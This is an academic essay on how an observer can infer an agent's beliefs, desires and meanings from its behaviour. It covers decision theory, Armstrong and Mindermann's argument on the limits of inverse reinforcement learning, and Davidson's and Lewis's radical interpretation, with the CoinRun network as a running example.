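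Even when the propositions are about the agent's own actions, the agent may not choose the one it ranks highest. Broome discusses twins who think alike and must each act nice or nasty. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and her sister gets 0. Suppose one twin is 0.9 confident that her sister will act as she does. In Jeffrey's theory, being nice is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to her, and being nasty is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet most people think that if she cares only about her own payoff, she should be nasty, because she gets more that way whatever her sister does.

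Broome concludes that the theory works better as an account of what agents value than of how they decide. An observer must therefore also find out how an agent decides. A twin who acts nasty may think that her sister's choice has nothing to do with hers, or she may think that the two choices are closely linked but disregard the link because she can't influence her sister.

### Whether the numbers describe the agent

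Some philosophers object more generally to inferring credences from representation theorems. They say such a theorem shows only that an observer can describe the agent as maximising expected utility with certain credences and utilities, not that the agent actually has them.

Lyle Zynda argued for this in 2000 with an alternative description of an agent, which *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through. The description replaces each credence *p* with 9*p* + 1, so 0.5 becomes 5.5 and certainty becomes 10. The new credences break the laws of probability. For example, if exactly one of two equally likely outcomes must happen, their credences now add up to 11 instead of 10. But the description also changes how the agent values its options, which is now by adding up (new credence × utility − utility) over the possible outcomes. Since (9*p* + 1)*u* − *u* = 9*pu*, each option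 scores nine times its expected utility, so the agent's choices stay the same and its preferences don't favour the ordinary credences over Zynda's.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* replies that these are two ways of writing down the same beliefs. We normally measure length so that the lengths of two rods laid end to end add up. We could instead write a length of *m* metres as 10 to the power *m*. A 2-metre rod would be written as 100 and a 3-metre rod as 1,000, and we would multiply these to get 100,000 for both together. Only the notation and the rule for combining numbers would change. In the same way, Zynda changes only the numbers used to represent beliefs and the rule for valuing options.

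This is convincing for Zynda's example, but it doesn't extend to the skewed agent, as the paper accepts. No change of notation turns equal credences in red and green into unequal ones. The paper treats theories in which agents have a separate attitude to risk similarly. For example, an agent might have a credence of only 0.25 in red but give a 0.25 chance of a prize as much weight as other agents give to a 0.5 chance. It would pay as much for a bet on red as the even agent does, but for a different psychological reason.

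Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that credences cannot be reduced to preferences. They imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes but still has opinions about what is likely. In 2011, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg rejected the use of representation theorems to define credences and utilities, partly because real people's preferences violate the theorems' axioms, so the theorems do not apply to them.

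A defender of the method could reply that credences also depend on evidence. If the lamp has turned red in 500 of 1,000 earlier levels, an agent that learns well should have a credence of about 0.5 in red, so the observer can rule out the skewed agent. I think most people would reason about each other this way.

 It does require an assumption about how well the agent learns, which its choices between bets do not supply.

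### Planners and rewards

So far, the agents have chosen well given their beliefs and desires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming this. They were interested in inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns what people want by watching them. Most versions assume that people choose optimally or make only random mistakes. But people's mistakes are often systematic, and a program that assumes mistakes are random will treat a systematic one as a preference.

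In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a reward function *R* gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. A planner *p* maps each reward function to a policy, and contains all the agent's skill, errors and biases. A planner–reward pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. The observer already knows how the environment works and what the agent's entire policy is, so further observation would add no information.

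The two doors provide a small example. Suppose the food is on the left and the agent either likes it or dislikes it. There are four possible planners:

| Planner | Action if the agent likes food | Action if the agent dislikes food |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | left | right |
| Takes the worst option | right | left |
| Always goes left | left | left |
| Always goes right | right | right |

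If the agent goes left, four of the eight pairs are compatible with its policy. It likes food in two of them and dislikes it in the other two.

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 generalises this. For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. This holds because *p* can be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward function. The second half of the theorem, that any planner capable of producing π does so for at least one reward function, is true by definition.

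In this model, the planner includes the agent's false beliefs. The food-avoider is wrong about where the food is and the bungler makes bad decisions, but both have the planner in the second row of the table. An observer who identified the planner would still have to separate what the agent believes from how it decides. She also doesn't need to suppose that the agent decides badly, because the CoinRun agent that jumps at the wall could want almost anything if it is always convinced that the next jump will achieve it and never learns from its failures.

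Three pairs are compatible with any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, and for the CoinRun agent they would be as follows:

- **The indifferent planner with zero reward.** The agent wants nothing and simply makes the moves it makes.
- **The greedy planner with a reward for following the policy.** At every moment, the agent wants to make exactly the move it is about to make. The reward is 1 for that move and 0 for all others, and the planner picks the move with the highest immediate reward.
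- **The anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward.** The agent hates making exactly those moves, and always does what it hates most.

Any ordinary explanation also has a reversed counterpart. Let −*p* be the planner that does with *R* what *p* does with −*R*. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so the pairs (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) produce the same policy. For example, an agent that collects coins might want them and be fairly good at getting them, or it might want to avoid them and be correspondingly bad at avoiding them.

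These pairs all predict the same behaviour, but an assistant that tries to give a person what he wants needs to know which pair is correct. The regret of a plan is how far it falls short of the best possible plan, as measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever plan the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which the plan's regret is at least half the largest possible.

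Suppose plans score from 0 to 10 under the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst plans. If the assistant's plan scores 7, its regret is 3. If the true reward function is the negative of this one, scores run from −10 to 0, the plan scores −7, and its regret is 7. The two regrets always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Since every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, the assistant can't rule out the worse case.

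### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists regularly face data that fit many hypotheses, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this preference does not rule out the hypothesis that an agent hates everything it does.

They measure the complexity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, its Kolmogorov complexity. Two short instructions are enough to turn the simplest pair compatible with the policy into a degenerate pair. The first, "apply the planner to the reward function", produces the policy. The second turns the policy into a degenerate pair, such as one whose planner ignores the reward function and follows that policy. If the simplest pair takes a million bits to describe and the extra instructions take 500, the degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,500. The reversed pair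 is also about as simple as the original, because the program only has to put a minus sign in front of each part.

This shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but the pair that people would consider reasonable might be simpler still. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex, and give three arguments for it:

- **A reasonable pair has to quantify every human bias.** In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such details.
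- **Judgements of rationality vary.** They differ between cultures and between people, and people sometimes change their minds about which answer to a puzzle is rational. A pair that matches one person's judgements therefore contains information that is not in the policy.
- **Nobody has found a simple method.** Philosophers and economists have tried for a long time to derive people's desires from their behaviour.

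The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to describe a very complex policy. It may also contain more information than the policy without needing a longer program, just as a short formula can generate a long table and also explain it. In the reports on the paper published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2018), one referee complained that the draft did not justify its assumption about complexity. A later explanation from the authors convinced the referee, who raised the paper's score. The same referee thought the regret bound added little to Everitt's theorem and considered the argument about simplicity the paper's main contribution.

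Small differences in length can also matter. In the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability. If the two minus signs add 10 bits, the reversed pair is about a thousand times less probable than the original. But the original isn't necessarily the shorter one. Programmers write "minimise the loss" as easily as "maximise the reward", and a program for an agent that takes the worst option need not be longer than one for an agent that takes the best.

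The lengths also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Such a language would not help an observer much, because she would need to know the correct pair to design it. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge the dependence on language and restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the short instructions really are short. What makes a language reasonable is an open question.

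Other measures of simplicity work little better. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy planner, which has to consult the policy once for every available move, but it does not penalise the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes the three standard pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other pairs could combine them, using one in some situations and another in the rest.

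A policy includes what the agent would do in every situation, so compatible pairs agree about every possible test of its behaviour. Physics is different. A physicist could describe the history of the universe with no initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens, but this list gives no predictions about experiments that nobody carried out, so physicists can test it against a real law. The usefulness of simplicity in physics therefore doesn't show that the argument proves too much.

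Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, because people often agree in their judgements of each other, they must share assumptions about what others want and how rational others are. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough for an observer to infer the rest from data.

### What an observer of a trained network knows

Someone who studies a trained network knows less than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, because she can test the network only in some situations and never knows its whole policy. She also can't dismiss the degenerate pairs as quickly. It would be absurd to say that a human wants nothing and merely acts, but this could be close to the truth for a CoinRun network if it has learned only a set of rules that link images to moves.

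She may know how the network was trained, including the reward and levels its developers used. This is good evidence about its policy, but it is less useful for choosing between compatible pairs, because training adjusts a network according to the reward its actions receive. A network that wants coins and plans well would receive the same reward as one that wants to avoid coins and plans perversely. To prefer the first explanation, she needs a further assumption about which internal mechanisms training tends to produce.

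She can also examine the mechanism, while Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has only the policy. They use a poker example to show how this might help. Alice holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house. Her opponent, Bob, has a better hand only if he holds a pair of tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls the bet, and the player with the better hand takes the money.

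She might want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. In this situation, one reward function is the negative of the other, and each comes with a different belief about Bob's hand. Her call fits both combinations, just as opening the left door fitted both the food-seeker and the food-avoider.

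Armstrong and Mindermann then write two short programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below one half. Anyone who could read Alice's program would know what she wants, provided that variables such as "card estimate" and "player estimate" stand for what their names suggest. The numbers inside a trained network have no such names.

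Even if we correctly identify what a number inside a network represents, we may still not know whether the network wants that number to be high or low. Suppose a network calculates a score for each move and always makes the move with the lowest score. An engineer would say that the network is trying to keep the score low. She would be assuming that the network generally does what it wants, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could not make.

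## Radical interpretation, or working out beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch

If an agent can talk, an observer can use its words as evidence as well as its choice of door. If the food-avoider says "The food is on the right" and then opens the left door, anyone who understands the sentence can distinguish it from the food-seeker. But an observer who took "right" to mean left would conclude that the agent wanted the food and knew where it was. The agent's words are evidence about its beliefs and desires only if the observer can also work out what they mean.

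### From translation to interpretation

The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine posed a version of this problem in his book *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist can try the word on other occasions, see when people assent, and write down "rabbit". But they would assent on the same occasions if the word meant "undetached part of a rabbit", because wherever there is a rabbit there are parts of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would then have to translate "the same", and could adjust that translation to suit either answer. Quine called this the indeterminacy of translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that indeterminacy goes beyond the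 idea that we must study meaning from the outside, as people trying to understand a speaker do, by adding that no single assignment of meanings and beliefs is the correct one.

Davidson took up the linguist's situation in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), but he wanted more than a translation manual. A manual might tell someone that "Schnee ist weiss" translates "La neige est blanche", and she could know this without knowing what either sentence means. Davidson's interpreter looks for a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true, for example:

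"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The theory has axioms for individual words and rules for combining them, so a finite theory covers sentences that nobody has uttered yet. Davidson adapted this format from the logician Alfred Tarski. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Davidson's philosophy of language, Tarski took for granted which sentences translate which and used this to define truth. Davidson instead took truth as already understood and required only that the statements the theory yields be true.

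This requirement looks too weak, because it is also true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson replied that the interpreter has to test the whole theory. An axiom that makes "Schnee" mean grass will give wrong results for other sentences, for instance when speakers point at snow and call it "Schnee". The "if and only if" statements must also hold as laws, and the one about grass does not, because if snow were black, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false even if grass were still green.

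### Why belief and meaning are hard to separate

In this theory, the interpreter's evidence is which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances. Holding a sentence true is an attitude, but the interpreter may be able to recognise it before knowing what the sentence means.

Suppose a large grey dog runs past and the speaker holds true a sentence that the interpreter has provisionally translated as "There goes a wolf". He may have mistaken the dog for a wolf, or the word she translates as "wolf" may also apply to large grey dogs. She could work out either the word's meaning or his belief about the animal if she knew the other. In "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974), Davidson treated this as a circle parallel to the one Ramsey had dealt with. Holding a sentence true depends on both belief and meaning, just as a choice depends on both belief and desire.

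Ramsey escaped his circle by using a proposition that the agent believes to degree 1/2. Davidson (1980), in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, admits that he has no equally precise method for belief and meaning. Following the principle of charity, his interpreter instead assumes that the speaker is mostly right and consistent, and looks for meanings that make him so. Agreement matters more, and she should expect more of it, about general regularities than about single cases, and about what is in plain view than about what he must infer. She can more easily accept that he is wrong about a dog in the distance than about one at his feet.

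Several combinations of meanings and beliefs may still fit the evidence. Davidson thinks this is no more troublesome than being able to give a weight in grams or ounces. The comparison works if the rival interpretations record the same facts in different ways, but it fails for the grey dog, because the speaker has made a mistake on only one of the interpretations. An interpreter who needs to know whether to warn him about wolves can't treat the two as equivalent. Davidson would expect further evidence, such as what the speaker calls the dog after stroking it, to decide most cases of this kind.

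### Preferences among sentences nobody has interpreted

The two circles overlap because both include belief, and Davidson argued in 1980 that an interpreter has to deal with them together. Ramsey's theory needs an account of meaning because the experimenter describes the bets in words. The theory of meaning also needs credences. The meaning of a word like "measles" depends partly on what the speaker counts as evidence of measles, and the interpreter can learn this only from how much one of his beliefs raises or lowers his confidence in another. Simple assent is also a poor starting point because it has no direct connection with action. To know that someone who utters a sentence holds it true, the interpreter must already assume a good deal about his intentions.

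Davidson therefore chose different evidence. The interpreter finds out which of two sentences the agent would prefer to be true, without knowing what either means. From many such preferences, she first identifies the logical connectives, then works out the agent's credences and utilities, and finally what the sentences mean.

She can start with the connectives because Jeffrey's theory uses only the logical structure of propositions. In that theory, the utility of a sentence that is bound to be true is an average of the utilities of any sentence *s* and its negation:

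u(bound to be true) = P(s) × u(s) + P(not-s) × u(not-s)

An average of two numbers can't be above both or below both. So if the agent ranks *s* above a sentence that is bound to be true, it can't also rank not-*s* above that sentence. The interpreter can look for this pattern without understanding the sentences.

Suppose the agent joins pairs of sentences with an unknown word, "nuk". For any sentences *s*, *t* and *u*, the interpreter compares how the agent ranks *s*, "*s* nuk *s*", and the long sentence "(*t* nuk *u*) nuk ((*t* nuk *u*) nuk (*t* nuk *u*))". If "nuk" means "not both", then "*s* nuk *s*" is the negation of *s* and the long sentence is always true, so the agent will never rank *s* and "*s* nuk *s*" both above the long sentence or both below it.

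Other meanings break the pattern. If "nuk" meant "and", "*s* nuk *s*" would be equivalent to *s*, and the agent would rank both on the same side of the long sentence. If it meant "if … then", "*s* nuk *s*" would have to be true for every *s*, so the agent would be indifferent between all such sentences. Davidson rules this out with a separate condition. He concludes that if the pattern holds for all sentences, a connective that depends only on the truth or falsity of the sentences it joins must mean "not both". Logicians call this connective the Sheffer stroke and can define "not", "and", "or" and the other connectives of this kind from it. For example, if the agent always ranks "*s* nuk *s*" level with "blip *s*", the interpreter can translate "blip" as "not".

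She can now compare credences. Let the utility of a sentence that is bound to be true be 0. Solving the equation above for the credence gives

P(s) = 1 / (1 − u(s)/u(not-s))

Take two sentences, *A* and *B*, that the agent likes equally:

| Sentence | Utility | Utility of its negation | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | −6 | 0.75 |

The agent would mind the negation of *B* more than the negation of *A*. Since both averages must come to 0, it must think the negation of *B* less likely. The interpreter can work this out without the numbers, using only the rankings that put *A* level with *B* and not-*A* above not-*B*. With some further axioms to guarantee enough sentences to compare, such rankings yield credences and utilities for all of them, up to the transformations that Jeffrey's theory allows. Davidson welcomes this freedom because it resembles the freedom to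 change what we take a person's words to mean if we also change what we take him to believe.

At this stage, the interpreter knows that the agent is fairly confident of *B* and would like it to be true, but she doesn't know what *B* means, so she has to look at the agent's surroundings. If the agent's credence in a sentence regularly rises when the coffee is ready and falls when it isn't, she can tentatively take the sentence to mean that the coffee is ready. Patterns among the sentences the agent holds true help her find words such as "all" and "some". She can recognize the sign for identity because an agent who accepts "*a* = *b*" and "*a* is *F*" also accepts "*b* is *F*". For words further from observation, she relies on which sentences the agent treats as evidence for which others. Once she knows what a sentence means, she can read a belief from the agent's credence in it and a desire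 from the utility the agent assigns it.

Davidson presents this as a conceptual exercise, and it would be hopeless in practice. The long sentence contains "nuk" five times, and few people have settled preferences about sentences like that. The agent must also rank logically equivalent sentences equally, however complicated they are. The exercise still shows that an interpreter need not know any of the agent's beliefs, desires or meanings in advance, provided she assumes that its preferences are coherent and that its beliefs about things like coffee generally respond to the facts. The second assumption replaces the knowledge of meanings used at Stanford. If an agent thought the coffee was ready only when the pot was empty, she would take its words for "the coffee is ready" to mean that the pot was empty.

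### Lewis and the facts about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the same name to a different problem. He imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his physical history, and what would have happened if things had been different. We don't yet know what he believes, desires or means. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine the rest, not how a real investigator could find it out. He says that the all-knowing interpreter is only a way to dramatise the question.

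The link between the physical facts and the rest is a common-sense theory of persons, which Lewis sums up in six principles:

- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires what he ought to by our lights, with allowance for how his evidence and training differ from ours.
- *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his bodily movements, so that what he does has the highest expected utility of the things he could do.
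- *Truthfulness*: Karl takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully in his language, so that he wants to say the word for "lion" only when there is a lion, and expects the same of others.
- *Generativity*: a finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the meanings of Karl's sentences.
- *Manifestation*: what Karl is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive.
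- *Triangle*: Karl has the same beliefs and desires whether we express them in his language or in ours.

In the two-door example, the agent's choice alone could not settle what it believes and wants, but the first two principles can help. Suppose the agent has smelled food behind the left door. By our lights, it ought to think the food is probably there, and if it thinks so, it has a good reason to open that door only if it likes food. The principles therefore favour interpreting the agent as a food-seeker, but only if smells are evidence for it as they would be for us.

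Lewis and Davidson disagree about where to begin. Lewis treats Davidson's problem as the part of his own problem where we already know which sentences Karl believes to be true in his language and must find out what they mean. He suspects that this part has no definite solution on its own, and that Davidson pays too little attention to beliefs that show in nonverbal behaviour. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from his evidence and all his behaviour, counting speech as one more kind of behaviour, and then to work out what his sentences mean. The first step uses only Charity and Rationalization, so it could in principle apply to an agent that never speaks.

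Lewis is also more optimistic than Quine about how far the facts determine the right interpretation. He accepts that some people, such as a compulsive thief, have attitudes too confused for any interpretation to fit perfectly. But he denies that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit all the principles perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He calls this a credo. It gives us a reason to look for more principles when an ambiguity turns up, but no reason to expect that common sense contains them.

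In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) corrected the original paper on one point. He now thought that we should interpret Karl as a member of his kind, not in isolation. He compared Karl to a Texas Instruments 58C calculator. In this model, a certain hardware state stores a particular ten-digit number in register 17. If a defect in one calculator changes what the state does, we still say that the calculator has the number in the register, because the state stores that number in 58Cs generally. Similarly, Karl might want fame even if the state he is in doesn't affect him the way the desire for fame affects most people.

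Lewis admits that an individual belongs to many kinds, broad and narrow, and that the choice between them can be indeterminate. This would matter for a CoinRun network that runs past the coin. Its kind might be all networks trained on the same levels, all networks with the same design, or only this network in its various possible states. If retrained networks that do go for coins count as the same kind, a state that leads them to coins might count as a desire for coins in the original network too, even though it doesn't lead that network to coins.

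### What the interpreter may use as evidence

Davidson's interpreter observes an agent's behaviour and its circumstances, and does not look inside the agent's head. Davidson also allows her, as evidence, facts about which sentences the agent holds true or prefers true. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne argues that because Davidson wants meaning to be open to public view, the evidence should in the end consist only of movements and sounds, not attitudes. In *What Thought Requires* (2001), Davidson concedes that anyone testing his theory would have to devise a way to tell which sentence an agent prefers true. He thinks the tester would notice a mistake about this, because the theory would then produce nothing intelligible.

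Lewis allows the interpreter to use every physical fact, inside the head and out, including the complete policy available to Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, as well as the mechanism that produces it. But his principles come from common sense and concern evidence, behaviour and speech, so knowing the mechanism is not enough to identify which internal state is a belief.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett instead tests an attribution by whether it predicts what the agent does. He says we can predict what a chess computer will do from its physical makeup, from what we know of its design, or by treating it as an opponent that wants to win and chooses its moves accordingly. He calls the last method the intentional stance. As Byrne recounts, Dennett came to hold that a system really is a believer if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, and that its beliefs are those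 in the most predictive interpretation.

Prediction alone does not resolve the ambiguities, although it is an appealing criterion when the agent is a machine. All the pairs of planners and rewards that fit the same policy make the same predictions. Dennett can exclude most of them only because the intentional stance also requires us to give the system the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and then to assume that it acts rationally on them. These requirements are close to Lewis's first two principles.

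Byrne discusses a thought experiment by Christopher Peacocke that shows why it matters whether the interpreter can look inside a system. A computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer has a vast list of what a typical human would do after any given history and stimulation, so the body behaves exactly like a person. Peacocke thinks the body has no beliefs or desires. Byrne finds this debatable, but points out that anyone who agrees with Peacocke can let the interpreter know such inner facts. If a network has learned only which move goes with which image, whether the interpreter attributes any desires to it could depend on whether she is allowed to know this.

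### A method and a claim about what attitudes are

An interpreter can use any of these methods without a view about what beliefs and desires are, just as a doctor can use a thermometer without thinking that having a fever consists in being disposed to produce a high reading. Interpretationism is the further view that to have a belief or desire is to be correctly interpretable as having it.

Byrne calls the view interpretivism. In Byrne's formulation for beliefs, a subject believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter with the appropriate information would be disposed to attribute that belief to the subject, and we can know this without empirical evidence. The interpreter must not know the subject's attitudes at the start, or the claim would be trivial. Byrne finds the view in both Dennett and Davidson, though their interpreters differ. Dennett's interpreter judges as we ordinarily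 do but without our lapses, while Davidson's begins like a scientist in a completely unfamiliar land. According to Byrne, Lewis does not hold the view, because he asks how some facts determine others and does not need an interpreter to do so.

Byrne's version of interpretationism can't do without the interpreter, who has beliefs herself. The view therefore can't explain belief in terms of something more basic, and Byrne denies that it tells us what facts about belief consist in. But it does affect what an observer can be ignorant about. If the food-seeker and food-avoider attributions were still equally good after an ideal interpreter had considered everything relevant, an interpretationist would say it was indeterminate whether the agent wanted food. Someone who used the same method but rejected interpretationism could say that the agent might still want food and that nobody could find out.

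### Whether an agent without language can believe anything

Davidson also argued that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. In *Davidson's Master Argument*, the philosopher Adina Roskies sets out one version of this argument, which starts from the premise that a creature with any such attitudes must have beliefs. Davidson holds that a creature with beliefs must have the concept of objective truth, which means understanding that things may not be as it believes they are. He thinks a creature can acquire this concept only by communicating with others.

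Davidson's example in *What Thought Requires* is an octopus that has learned to respond differently to the letters V and W. One day it reacts to a V as it was trained to react to a W. This is an error only by our classification. Whatever the octopus does fits some rule, so its behaviour gives us no reason to think it was trying to apply our concept, or any concept. To make a mistake in the relevant sense, it would have to be able to recognise that it had made one.

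Davidson thinks a second creature makes the idea of error possible. In his example, two individuals see a lion, and each hides behind a tree in sight of the other. After this has happened several times, each connects the other's reaction with lions. Then one day the light is poor, and one of them reacts to a lion as he normally would to a gazelle. Their reactions now differ, so each can be checked against the other. The second creature also helps fix what a thought is about. A lion causes a belief by way of light and nerve signals, but Davidson holds that the belief is about the lion rather than the light because the lion is the nearest cause the two observers share. He calls this arrangement triangulation and treats it as necessary but not sufficient for thought.

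In a well-known counterexample described by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a different tree, but the dog stands barking up the oak. It seems natural to say that the dog thinks the cat is up there. Davidson asked whether the dog thinks the cat went up an oak or up the oldest tree in sight. Nothing the dog does favours one description over the other. This shows that our words are too fine-grained for the dog's state, but a belief could be coarse and still be false. If the dog later gave up and sniffed around the other trees, it would be correcting a mistake, even if it had no concept of a mistake.

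Roskies argues that evidence from developmental and comparative psychology shows the argument to be unsound, whether "concept of belief" means something demanding, something minimal or something in between. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. Young children are a problem for the demanding reading. Most three-year-olds who know that someone moved a toy while its owner was away expect the owner to look for it in the new place. If having beliefs required the kind of understanding of false belief that these children seem to lack, they would have no beliefs, even though they can already talk about the toy.

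The philosopher Diana Couto reads Davidson more modestly, as claiming only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. The difference between the two readings is close to the difference between using interpretation as a method for finding out beliefs and accepting interpretationism, the view that beliefs are whatever an ideal interpreter would attribute. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces Davidson's conclusion to constraints on the interpreter, who can succeed only if she takes many of her subject's beliefs to be about the things that cause them. A limit on what she can find out is also a limit on what beliefs the subject has only if interpretationism is true. Those who reject it can accept that the dog's thoughts are hard to identify precisely and still think it has some.

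For a network that runs through a maze and has no language, Davidson's stronger conclusion would mean that the original question has no answer, because the network would want neither the coin nor the end of the level. Passing the coin would be a mistake only by its trainers' classification, as with the octopus. Davidson says that someone could in principle build a thinking machine, but he would require much more of it than skill in mazes.

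I think the dog gives an engineer good reason to reject his conclusion, and she could do so and keep using credences and utilities to predict where the network will go. But she could not use his method, because the network has no sentences to have preferences among. She can't begin with its connectives or check an attribution against what it says. Four of Lewis's six principles are about language, so they don't apply either. The other two, Charity and Rationalization, require her to decide what a network whose only inputs have been game levels ought to believe, and what would count as a good reason for its moves.

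## The assumption that the agent is mostly right

Davidson's interpreter and Lewis's both rely on the principle of charity, which has one part about truth and another about rationality. Under the first, an interpreter should take most of an agent's beliefs to be true, especially beliefs about things the agent is well placed to observe. If an agent correctly believes that there is food behind the left door, an observer who sees it open that door has good reason to think it likes food. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, complains that Davidson often conflated the two parts. They are different assumptions, since a perfectly coherent set of beliefs can be false.

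### From one name to a whole language

The philosopher Neil Wilson introduced the principle in 1959 to explain how a name comes to refer to someone. *Knowledge and Content* (Siantonas, 2023) describes his example. A man called Charles makes five statements about "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction), and was married to Boudica. We understand all of Charles's other words, and we search the universe for the person he means. Julius Caesar fits the first four statements, but Boudica lived a century after him, and a different man fits the fifth. Wilson chooses the individual who makes the most statements true, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

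Wilson doesn't ask how Charles came by his opinions. As Siantonas points out, Charles might have memorised eight sentences as a boy, half of them false, and then happened to forget most of the false ones.

Quine extended the idea to his linguist, who at first understands none of the people's words. If her translation has them saying something absurd, she should suspect the translation, because "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". He later gave a narrower rule, "save the obvious". For example, if people standing in the rain won't assent to a sentence, she has a reason not to translate it as "It is raining". Jackman notes that the rule covers only truths that nearly everyone accepts without hesitation. He also thinks Quine turned Wilson's account of what makes a name refer to someone into a rule of thumb for finding out what words mean.

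Davidson made charity general and compulsory. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argues that charity "is forced on us" because an interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker holds true can't begin to interpret them unless she assumes that she and the speaker agree about most things.

### How much agreement to look for

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Davidson's philosophy of language points out that his occasional advice to maximise agreement is misleading. Suppose you and a friend are watching a ketch, a two-masted boat, and he says "Look at that handsome yawl". A yawl is a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch, but if there is fog, he has more likely made a mistake. An interpreter trying to maximise agreement would be tempted to reinterpret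 the word in both cases.

Davidson's considered policy is to optimise agreement, which means allowing for errors that common sense or science can explain. If your friend mistakes one boat for another in fog, for example, the fog explains the error. The interpreter should therefore prefer an interpretation that attributes several explicable errors to the agent over one that attributes a single error that makes no sense.

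We can't count a person's true beliefs, because one belief can commit her to endlessly many others. Jackman observes that someone who thinks John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than one, fewer than four, fewer than five and so on. He proposes weighting beliefs by how firmly the person holds them. We can test firmness by asking which of two beliefs she would keep if she learned that one was false. On this measure, a person can be mostly right even if she is wrong about many details.

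### Why Davidson thinks most beliefs must be true

Charity as described so far is a policy for interpreters, and an interpreter might follow it and be wrong about the agent. Davidson drew the stronger conclusion that anyone who has beliefs at all is in fact mostly right. His argument has three main premises:

- A belief has its content through its place among other beliefs.
- Error is possible only against a background of truth.
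- The simplest beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them.

To support the claim about content, Davidson asked whether ancient people who thought the earth was flat were thinking about the earth at all. If they did not believe it was a large, solid body circling a hot star, it is unclear what their belief was about. A well-known example from Saul Kripke suggests otherwise. Suppose someone's only belief about the logician Gödel is that he proved a certain theorem, and that another man actually proved it. The belief still seems to be about Gödel, because the name was passed down to the speaker by people who knew him. Tyler Burge's example is a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, but we would say he has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some wider class of ailments.

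Jackman replies that an interpreter must weigh all of a person's beliefs together. The patient also believes that he has the condition doctors call arthritis, and he would give up his opinion about his thigh if a doctor corrected him. An interpreter who treats the first belief as true because he holds it more firmly will take him to be thinking about arthritis. This reply handles both examples, but it also allows a person to be wrong about nearly everything specific he believes about a subject.

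The claim about error is plausible for the two friends watching the boat, who can disagree about it only because they agree about masts, sails and which boat they are looking at. But people can also understand each other when the beliefs they share are false, as medieval astronomers did when they argued about the crystal spheres that supposedly carried the planets. Davidson could answer that we can interpret the astronomers only because they were right about where the planets appeared in the sky. But that shows only that some of their beliefs had to be true, not that most of them did.

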